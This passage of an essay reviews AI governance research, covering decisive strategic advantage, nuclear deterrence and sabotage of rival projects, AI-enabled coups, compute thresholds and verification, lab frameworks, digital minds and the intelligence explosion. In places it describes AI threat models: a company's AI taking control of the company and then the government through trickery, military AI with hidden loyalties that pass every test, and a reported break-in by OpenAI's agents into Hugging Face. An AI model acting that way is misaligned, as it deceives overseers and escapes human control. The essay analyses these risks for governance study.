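A company would also have to overcome the state it operates in, which could seize its computers or arrest its managers. Christiano thought a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, which surprised Kokotajlo, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than fighting it. He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken control of the company. If this is possible, state intervention is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A government that nationalized the leading project would also inherit its lead.

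Other countries could form a coalition and pool their research. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depended on a small number of talented people who talk to one another in person. That seems less persuasive now that computing power matters so much, since allies can share chips more easily than they can bring their researchers together. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage itself.

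A lead would have to be much larger to be decisive against a state with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company, distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, and only this level would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

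AI might make such a monopoly possible by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by improving missile defence. But the leader would need almost complete success, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If a rival had six submarines at sea and the leader had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all six would be only 74 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 94 percent, but few governments would accept even a 6 percent risk of losing their largest cities.

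Deterrence might fail in other ways. A leader with an extremely persuasive AI could gain control of a rival's government without attacking it, and nobody would know when to retaliate. A nuclear power might also hesitate to start a nuclear war over a gradual loss of influence. Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead much harder to achieve by force, but they don't rule one out.

### The case for a power that could stabilize the world

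A decisive lead isn't desirable just because it is possible, but Kokotajlo gave one reason to want one. He thought that people who had built a safe AI might choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects instead of taking over the world. This is an example of the conditional stabilization that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn recommended. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a similar reason for strong control over other dangerous inventions.

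Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. An enforcer that allowed only one project to continue would reduce this to 5 percent. If countries couldn't agree on a ban in time, many people might prefer such an enforcer to a 40 percent chance of disaster.

But the same arithmetic applies to the enforcer. If ten leaders held this power one after another, and each had a 5 percent chance of abusing it, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. The harm could also be permanent, as Bostrom had warned about a bad singleton. Even a well-meaning leader could make a mistake, such as banning a technology that people later needed to survive, and an enforcer that suppressed criticism might never discover it.

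In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a broader objection about who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Both worked in the field, Cremer as a researcher at FHI and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Among other things, they worried about the danger of taking exceptional actions to prevent a catastrophe.

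In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value rather than as human extinction. They say it depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, which hold roughly that people should maximize total well-being, use technology to go beyond human limits and give great weight to the distant future. Most people don't share these values, yet the field often claims to speak for all of humanity. Cremer and Kemp call this undemocratic and say the approach suits the interests of elites who also contribute to existential risk.

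How a stabilizing power defined existential catastrophe could affect what it did. If humanity lived well on Earth for millions of years but never settled other planets, a techno-utopian might call that an existential catastrophe, though most people probably wouldn't. An authority that used the broader definition might feel entitled to override a majority who were content to stay. The point about elites also applies to AI, because the companies and governments most likely to gain a decisive lead are the ones whose competition makes the technology more dangerous.

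One reply is that a case for emergency powers needn't depend on these values. Almost everyone wants to avoid being killed, whatever they think about space settlement, so an authority limited to preventing mass death would have much wider support. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn used their vector field method to try to find recommendations of this kind. But agreeing that a danger is real doesn't settle who should have the power to prevent it, and someone could accept every estimate of the risk and still oppose letting an AI company enforce a worldwide ban.

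A defender of the stabilizing power might also point out that doing nothing isn't democratic either, because developers already expose billions of people to danger without asking them. This is a good argument for stopping the developers, but it best supports action by governments under laws and treaties. It doesn't give a private project the right to rule the people it claims to protect.

Several countries could share control, so that no one could use the power unless, say, three of five governments agreed. This would reduce the risk of abuse by any one leader. It would also make the power slower to use, and the countries would need to keep any member from copying the AI and using it alone.

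### One assumption, two strategies

Two works from 2025 warn that AI could give someone overwhelming power. Tom Davidson, whose forecast of takeoff speed appeared earlier, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Their main concern is that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share Dafoe's worry that AI could make the cooperation of human soldiers unnecessary, and they apply it to officials too. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that obeyed only him. The leaders of an AI company might build secret loyalties into military robots that would pass every test and later turn on the government. A few officials might also keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. That last possibility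 makes a lead dangerous even if the leading country never attacks another.

Their remedies include rules against helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for important functions from more than one supplier, so that no single company could disable or control all of the systems.

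Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rival countries instead. They expect states to fear a rival's bid for AI dominance, because success would leave everyone else at the winner's mercy and failure might release an AI that nobody could control. A threatened state could therefore sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack would bring devastating retaliation.

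They think something like this standoff already exists, and that it would be more stable if states explained in advance how they would respond to provocations, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Their historical examples are not entirely reassuring. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases people feared what a rival would become, but neither attack took place.

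*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this kind of deterrence as promising but risky. It has an advantage over a race because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. Deterrence would probably delay the most advanced AI without stopping it permanently, and it could lead to war. Better security is usually good for AI safety, but if developers became very good at protecting their projects from hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

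Sabotage also depends on noticing the danger in time. If a leader's AI doubled in capability every week, a rival that took two months to discover the project and agree on a response would face a system more than 250 times as capable as it had been at the start of those two months. Sharing information about data centres would help, but much of an intelligence explosion could come from better software on computers that were already running.

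The two strategies protect against different people. The threat of sabotage might stop a government from trying to dominate the world, but would do little to stop its leader from using AI against his own citizens. Giving more groups access to powerful AI could protect a country from its leader, but could also increase the risk of theft or misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want strict controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Those controls are compatible with the coup paper's remedies if legislatures, courts and independent auditors can also use the restricted systems, but much less compatible if only the president and one company have access.

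Kokotajlo has since proposed a plan that relies less on threats. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence that he wrote with many co-authors. In their scenario, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding.

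## Questions that later governance research took over

In 2018, Dafoe asked how rivals could check on each other, which the United States and China would have to do under Kokotajlo's plan. Researchers have since turned that question into engineering problems about chips and data centres. Other questions from the early years are also still studied, usually in a form that makes sense to people who doubt that AI will suddenly become superintelligent.

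Maas (2023) reviewed the field's literature in the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*. He sorted research by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies what governments and others could do, or proposes a policy. The speed of takeoff, which Dafoe put near the start of his agenda, is one small topic in the first group, alongside chip supply chains, public opinion, existing laws and the history of other technologies. Maas found more organized research on the problem than on concrete proposals. He estimates that he covered at most 70 percent of the work on many questions, partly because much of it is unpublished.

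### Measuring AI's inputs

Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the main inputs to AI progress, which he thought were computing power, talent, data, insight and money. They would track each input for every important company and country, and look for an "AI production function", a formula that predicts progress from the inputs. This was partly to find out whether a sudden increase in one input might set off rapid progress.

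Epoch AI's figures on computing power and algorithms continue this work, as do the 2026 estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could also use such measurements, estimating a developer's capabilities from its computing power. Governments could require developers and cloud companies to report how much computing power they use for training.

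The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 2,900 chips would take 100 days to reach that threshold. A regulator can notice a project of that size more easily than it can judge how capable the resulting model will be.

The threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power, or about 320 of the same chips for 100 days. The model would be just as dangerous, but its training would fall well below the threshold. Regulators therefore still need the forecasts Dafoe wanted, whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion.

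### Verification and computing power

Dafoe thought in 2018 that countries would find it hard to verify an agreement on AI, though technical tools might help. Sastry and colleagues look for such tools in hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects. Large training runs often use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Inspectors can also measure how much computing power a developer has. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and suppliers can refuse to sell to a particular buyer.

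These properties could help governments see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets chips and enforce rules. For example, manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data. The chips would still work for small jobs, but thousands couldn't combine for a huge training run. Another design would give several parties joint control over a risky training run, so that none could start it alone. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

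Later governance research also describes an international registry of AI chips, which would need very accurate records. If 1 percent of a million registered chips went missing, whoever had those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in 29 days.

A registry also doesn't show what the chips are doing. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) list what else inspectors would have to check, including where a chip is, what kind of job it is running, what data a developer used and whether the developer trained its model as claimed. They describe many of the necessary tools as hypothetical and don't claim that anyone can build them. Some of these tools could also let a government spy on people who use the hardware legitimately, which is a smaller version of the danger in Bostrom's surveillance proposal. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving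 small-scale computing out of any such system.

Dafoe had also considered which international body might do the checking. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews possible models, giving examples, criticisms and proposals for applying each to AI. It leaves the models' effectiveness largely to further research, so governments have more designs to choose from than in 2018 but not much more evidence about which would work.

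### State control

Dafoe asked when states might "securitize" AI, or treat it as a matter of national security, and how they might close off research or computing power. Sastry and colleagues describe how, by 2024, governments had restricted exports of computing hardware to competing countries and invested heavily in domestic chip production. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, which would go much further than these measures. Since states have already intervened, researchers now have to work out which interventions make war or an accident less likely.

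In his later handbook chapter, Dafoe gives states a reason to care about AI even without superintelligence. He argues that some general-purpose technologies are so important to industry and armies that a country can hardly be a great power without them. A state that believes this about AI will want to control it even if it expects steady progress.

The agenda also recommends studying how states have tried to control other technologies. The Institute for Law & AI's review includes China's attempt to copy American stealth aircraft between 1991 and 2018. China had limited success, even though it had blueprints, former engineers and access to the wreck of a plane that crashed in Serbia. By analogy, spies might struggle to reproduce an advanced chip factory. A trained AI model is easier to steal, because a thief with enough chips can run a copy.

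### The conduct of laboratories

By 2018, several AI companies had adopted rules for themselves. Dafoe suggested studying why earlier attempts at self-regulation by international companies had succeeded or failed. The main successors to those early rules are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company states what dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. GovAI says in its 2024 annual report that leading companies drew on its work for their frameworks, as did the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the first authoritative international report on AI risks.

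The frameworks fit what Dafoe calls "scalable governance" in his handbook chapter, meaning solutions to present problems that will also help with extreme ones. A company can use the same procedure for a model that helps amateur hackers and for a far more dangerous successor.

A framework helps only if the company follows it. The Institute for Law & AI's review includes several voluntary schemes from other industries that failed. One was Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track a user's activity. In another, Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom asked companies to volunteer data about nanotechnology. Some environmental schemes, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's, had mixed success. This record is a good reason for laws and outside audits as well.

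An auditor may be able to send a model questions and read its answers without seeing how it works inside. Reuel and colleagues point out that better methods for testing a model from the outside would make third-party auditing more thorough. The auditor also has to know that the company is using the same model it submitted for testing. Dafoe had asked what advice to give laboratories, and researchers now also have to work out how a laboratory could prove that it followed the advice.

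### Public opinion

Dafoe worried that people's reactions to AI might push governments into hasty regulation, noting that public opinion had led to bans on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. Forty-one percent supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it, but 82 percent thought that AI or robots needed careful management.

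Later surveys have covered more groups. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers. According to Dafoe's handbook chapter, the respondents' median forecast gave broadly human-level AI an 8 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 22 percent chance within twenty. The Institute for Law & AI's review also includes studies of which developers people trust and whether they think AI systems should have rights. Other researchers have tried to predict how opinions would change after a "warning shot", such as a serious but limited accident.

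Survey questions have thus shifted from whether people want regulation to whom they would trust to carry it out. The surveys still don't give the public a share in decisions, which was Erman and Furendal's complaint about the field.

### Races

Dafoe expected international cooperation to start with norms, then limited treaties, and only later strong institutions. Norms can arise without a formal agreement, he wrote, but they tend to be crude. The 2026 calls to slow down began with norms. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

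Teams in the 2013 race model can't agree to slow down together, but by 2026 the heads of competing companies were publicly discussing such an agreement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and that incident could have prompted the discussion without any influence from race theory.

### What the questions still assume

None of these questions requires an intelligence explosion, but each still depends on some claim about AI or about the people who govern it.

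| Question | Later form | What it still assumes | What it no longer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast are AI's inputs growing? | Thresholds and reporting rules for computing power | More computing power usually makes AI more capable | A sudden jump in progress |
| Could rivals verify an agreement? | Tools for checking chips, training runs and audits | Some AI is dangerous enough for countries to limit | A decisive lead for one side |
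| When would states take control? | Export controls and threats of sabotage | AI brings military or economic power | A lead that comes from an explosion |
| What should laboratories do? | Safety frameworks and outside audits | Future models may be much more dangerous | A single chance to get safety right |
| What will the public accept? | Surveys of trust and support for regulation | Public opinion can change policy | Any view about superintelligence |
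| How could developers avoid a race? | Proposals to coordinate the pace of progress | Fear of falling behind makes developers take risks | A winner who takes everything |

The answers may still depend on the earlier assumptions about superintelligence, even though later research asks the questions without them. For example, testing a model every three months may be enough if AI's abilities double once a year, but a safety framework based on that schedule would be almost useless if they doubled every week. Verification could also be too slow at that pace.

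### How much came from Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its closing statement that leading AI laboratories, government agencies and research centres now pursue topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department. That description of the topics is fair. The institute also credited itself with inspiring a whole "ecosystem of organizations", which is harder to show.

Citations give only modest support to the claim that later research took over questions from Dafoe's agenda. Sastry and colleagues cite the agenda for the general question of how norms, institutions and policies could change the course of AI for the better. On the importance of computing power, they credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang, which Dafoe also cites. Reuel and colleagues describe the agenda as mainly about social and political problems, and their own work as narrower. They make one direct connection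 to it, linking the need for technical security to Dafoe's warning about a race that sacrifices safety. They also compare their field to the technology that helps regulators supervise banks.

Authorship shows closer ties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33 authors, six of whom worked on it while at GovAI. The paper on computing power has 19, including four from GovAI and two, Brundage and O'Keefe, who had previously worked at FHI or GovAI. GovAI had left Oxford by then, so the connection was mostly through people.

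The University of Oxford's 2021 case study, which the university wrote to claim credit, goes further. It cites a House of Lords committee that heard from Bostrom in 2017 and then recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI, which many universities would also have asked for. The committee also recommended that applicants for AI research grants show awareness of possible misuse. That recommendation is closer to FHI's research on malicious use, but it was not legally binding.

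The case study's best evidence about laboratories is a 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended stronger outside audits and better reporting of AI incidents. OpenAI said it would adopt several of the recommendations. According to the case study, Brundage led the FHI contributors, but its staff list shows that he left Oxford in August 2018, twenty months before the report came out. Oxford still contributed through Dafoe and Leung.

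FHI may have had more influence through funding. Open Philanthropy committed almost $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020, and told the university that FHI was an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". If FHI helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund this work, it indirectly helped fund researchers who had never worked there. But researchers with the same funder can also choose similar questions because of that funding, without influencing one another.

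The Institute for Law & AI's review discusses a related problem: in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, a few people's opinions may shape so many others that everyone seems to have reached the same conclusion independently. Research priorities could spread in the same way. The review comes from this community too, since GovAI's 2018 report describes Maas, who wrote the review, as a GovAI researcher.

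Many of the questions are also older than FHI. Dafoe based his idea of an international safety agency on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and recommended studying the failed nuclear negotiations of 1946 and the arms control efforts that led to a 1972 treaty on missile defence. In discussing accidents, he drew on Charles Perrow's theory that failures are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. An arms control expert with no connection to Oxford could have asked how to verify limits on AI. FHI probably did more to collect such questions and find people to work on them than to invent them.

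Politicians also get their ideas from elsewhere. Maas's review lists the 2023 film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* among the influences on policy. The film deepened President Biden's concern about AI before he signed an executive order on it that year.

### Where the researchers went

Several people in this history now work for the institutions they used to study. According to GovAI's staff page, Dafoe is still at Google DeepMind, where the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart is a senior research scientist. Drexler is at RAND Europe, a policy research organization, and Zhang teaches political science at Syracuse University. Brundage and O'Keefe were at OpenAI when they helped write the paper on computing power.

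Jade Leung has gone furthest in government. She helped found GovAI, then worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she says she is kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had expressed the same worry in their desideratum of non-turbulence. The AI Security Institute originated from a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which suggests that the companies' leaders influenced its creation more directly than any research centre did.

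GovAI has since trained many more people, and more than a hundred now take part in its full-time fellowships each year. GovAI reports that its alumni have worked in the US Senate, the Department of War, the EU AI Office and the leading AI companies. In its report for 2025, it announces plans to expand its presence in Washington and to train people in careers other than research and policy.

These posts put former researchers in a position to influence decisions, but don't show which decisions they changed. The posts do support Dafoe's view in 2020 that much of the field's value would come from training experts. They also create a conflict of interest. An expert at an AI company may persuade it to take precautions, but has less freedom to criticize it in public and may own shares that gain value if it wins the race. Governments that want advice from people without such ties therefore have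 fewer experts to choose from.

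## Questions that were dropped, and those that came back

Questions about rules for AI chips and outside audits matter even if superintelligence is impossible, but some of FHI's other questions don't. Policies on citizens who can copy themselves, or on who owns distant galaxies, would be unnecessary if AI only made offices more productive. These questions were the most likely to be dropped when researchers turned to transformative AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and a new paper by Bostrom returned to most of them.

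### Which questions researchers really left

Research groups rarely announce that they have stopped studying something, so the evidence has to come from what later documents cover. Conditional stabilization never disappeared. Dafoe asked in his agenda whether one or more racers could stabilize the world, and by 2024 Sastry and colleagues were describing chips that would give several parties joint control over a risky training run. Such joint control is a much smaller measure than a singleton or worldwide surveillance, but larger measures have returned too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a single international project should have a monopoly on developing AGI and should make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

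Researchers can now study part of the problem of consent in a world of super-persuaders experimentally, because ordinary language models can already change people's minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Such experiments measure what people believe, so they don't answer Bostrom and colleagues' question of whether a deal with a super-persuader is voluntary. Bostrom and colleagues suggested, among other things, giving each person an "AI guardian" that would have to approve such deals.

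Digital minds and space were missing from the field's main agenda from the start. No heading in Dafoe's agenda mentions either, although he revised the policy paper with Bostrom and Flynn the same year. Digital minds kept a small place in the wider field, since Maas's 2023 review includes surveys on whether AI systems should have rights.

The main evidence that space has been neglected comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write that the world isn't yet seriously considering how to divide resources outside the solar system. They also say that almost nobody has tried to work out legal protections for digital people. They were arguing for more work on both subjects, which gave them a reason to stress the neglect.

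The agenda's cluster on ideal governance covered values, institutions and positive visions of the future. Researchers developed the part on institutions, for instance by reviewing possible models for an international AI agency. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had wanted governments to be able to rewrite basic rules quickly during a crisis, but company safety frameworks instead try to settle the rules beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse also prefer early agreement. They suggest that countries define a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that slow, steady progress doesn't make everyone too complacent to act.

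### Why these questions lost ground

The shift away from assuming superintelligence best explains why researchers neglected questions about space, since dividing up the galaxies seems pointless unless technology is about to advance enormously. It explains less well why they did little work on ideal governance, because people would need good institutions for any very powerful AI, superintelligent or not.

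Researchers may also have worried that some questions would sound too strange to officials. Dafoe's agenda omits digital minds, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Difficulty only partly explains why researchers dropped the question of AI consciousness, since they kept working on how to verify a treaty on AI, which is also very hard. Engineers can test parts of a verification system, such as whether a chip reports its location correctly, but scientists have no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious.

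The turn to transformative AI gave sceptics of superintelligence a reason to ignore these questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe another reason, which applies to people who expect superintelligence. Many of them think everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails, humanity permanently loses control, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve all other problems. On this view, studying votes for digital minds today is a waste of time.

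### Digital minds after 2018

Some of the work continued elsewhere. Bostrom went on writing about digital minds with Carl Shulman, his co-author on the 2013 race model. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they asked what people would owe to minds with much stronger claims to resources than any human has.

If a digital mind could live as well as a person on a thousandth of the resources, the budget for one person could support a thousand such minds. A government that wanted only to maximize well-being would then leave nothing for humans. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively trying to respect them could be disastrous for humanity. They wanted people to plan which kinds of minds to create.

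Their *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which Bostrom dates to 2020, covered a wider range of questions and gave some practical advice. For example, they recommended that the largest AI organizations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why companies might handle the issue badly. Customers will want assistants and companions that seem human, so companies will probably build AI that acts as if it has feelings, whether or not it does. But companies also benefit if their AI wants to serve and denies being conscious. Market pressure could therefore make an AI's own statements unreliable evidence both for and against its being conscious.

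They suggest that the law might require conscious AI to be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say whether it wants to leave its situation. Anyone with a saved copy of a digital person could restart them, so a right to leave would also require a ban on restarting copies that had objected to being restarted. Digital people might also have rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans.

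Such rights could make AI safer by giving it something to gain from peaceful cooperation. But they could also help AI take power gradually, and concern for AI welfare might rule out some methods of controlling it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most urgent task is to research which rights would be desirable, and they don't call for granting as many as possible.

The older paper is more helpful on voting. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same problem with "one AI instance, one vote" but don't propose an alternative, whereas Bostrom and colleagues had already worked through three responses.

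### A century of progress in ten years

All these questions become urgent if technology is about to advance very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the United States would probably have acted very differently and taken far more risks.

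If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would still think at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their argument depends on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort increases by about 4 percent a year. Each year, AI companies can run models about ten times as efficiently and have about 2.5 times as much computing power, so they could run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable AI. That is an increase of 2,400 percent a year, 600 times the human rate. This growth hardly matters to science while AI does little of the research, but it would matter a great deal once AI contributed as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within twenty years.

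Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, given both effects, effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress.

| Research effort | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |
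| Needed for a century of progress | 1.9 times | 600 times |
| Needed if experiments and equipment cause delays | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| AI after it matches humans, cautious estimate | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI after it matches humans, high estimate | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

The cautious estimate assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. At one point MacAskill and Moorhouse say that without further growth in training, the increase over ten years would be ten-billion-fold, but the growth rates in their cautious scenario give a ten-million-fold increase. Either increase would be far more than enough.

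This claim assumes less than the one in *Superintelligence*, because companies can keep adding computers and running more copies even if no machine improves itself explosively. MacAskill and Moorhouse give self-sustaining software improvement about an even chance, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the feedback that Chan, Cunningham and others have since tried to measure.

The weakest part of the argument concerns physical work. They allow for slow experiments by raising the required effort to 10,000-fold, but no amount of thinking can shorten a five-year drug trial if the only way to learn the result is to wait. They reply that the world could still average a century of progress with medicine at a standstill, if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough.

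That reply supports the main claim better than it supports the list of dangers drawn from it. A century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself produce drone swarms or asteroid mines. Those would also have to be built quickly, so MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a further prediction, that robots will eventually build more robots and factories with little human labour. They expect this "industrial explosion" to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Governments might therefore face the dangers that come mostly from software, such as persuasion and hacking, years before the others.

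### The old list and the new one

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important results of rapid progress "grand challenges", meaning developments that could make the future much better or worse depending on how people handle them. Their ten challenges cover most of the same topics as the twelve desiderata, though the two lists match only approximately.

| Desideratum, 2018 | Grand challenge, 2025 | Main change |
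|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI takeover | Little, since other writers already cover the subject |
| Conditional stabilization | Highly destructive technologies; new competitive pressures | More attention to defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Continuity | Power-concentrating mechanisms | Preventing coups matters more than keeping people's present positions |
| Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity | Abundance | Shared wealth is also a reason for rivals to cooperate |
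| Mind crime prevention; population policy | AI agents and digital minds | Includes legal rights for AI and liability for harm it causes |
| Expeditious progress | Space governance | Dividing the resources of space matters as well as reaching them |
| First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Epistemic disruption | AI might supply some of the wisdom |
| Adaptability | Value lock-in mechanisms; unknown unknowns | Technology could make a set of values permanent |
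| Non-turbulence; speed and decisiveness | None | Speed makes every challenge harder |

The treatment of space has changed most. Bostrom and colleagues discussed it mainly as wealth that humanity shouldn't waste, enough for perhaps 10⁵⁸ digital minds or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who would get these resources. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so the first country to build an industry in space could come to dominate all others without attacking anyone. Other star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

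Governments can already act on the question of how to govern outer space. Countries may agree on a major new space treaty by about 2027, and the last important one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. A new treaty could require broad international consent before anyone sends a mission beyond the solar system. It could also set limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Those limits would place little burden on countries today, and lawyers could draft them without believing in superintelligence.

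On persuasion, MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know AI can argue for anything may stop listening to arguments altogether, including good ones. An AI guardian wouldn't solve this, because someone who distrusts all AI would ignore the guardian too. They suggest that AI systems could earn trust through a public record of accurate forecasts, though a record takes time to build.

### Problems that can't wait for superintelligence

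MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to a future AI. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late. But a group could use fairly ordinary AI to seize a government before superintelligence exists. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

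Other opportunities disappear once people know who is winning. The United States and China could each promise now to share power and wealth if it develops superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country had developed superintelligence, it would have no reason to make the promise.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had applied the same reasoning to power as well as money. They wrote that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives. Neither paper solves the problem of making a winner keep its promises, which the windfall clause also had. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help, for example by enforcing treaties. They also warn that such "commitment technology" could bind countries to an agreement forever, even if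 every party came to regret it.

The paper's advice on slowing an intelligence explosion comes close to conditional stabilization. A leading power, such as the United States and its allies, could build a lead large enough to use "stabilising measures" during the fastest period of change, while promising to share the benefits. Another option is to start the explosion earlier. If developers find the easy software improvements now, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once, so the fastest period might be less extreme. Starting earlier would also leave less time beforehand for the preparation that the rest of the paper recommends.

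### Bostrom's turn to shareholders

Four months after MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Bostrom (2025) proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. In a preamble for the forum LessWrong, Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo". He says he isn't highly convinced of the plan but wants people to be able to compare it with others.

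His main reason is that property law is old and well tested, while a new international body could take years to set up and might fail under pressure. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose seizing the company. Rival states could also profit from its success, which might make them less inclined to race against or sabotage it.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

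This comparison is about money more than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1 percent of the company's shares, their owners would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But founders and governments would have a strong incentive to keep the shares with the most votes for themselves.

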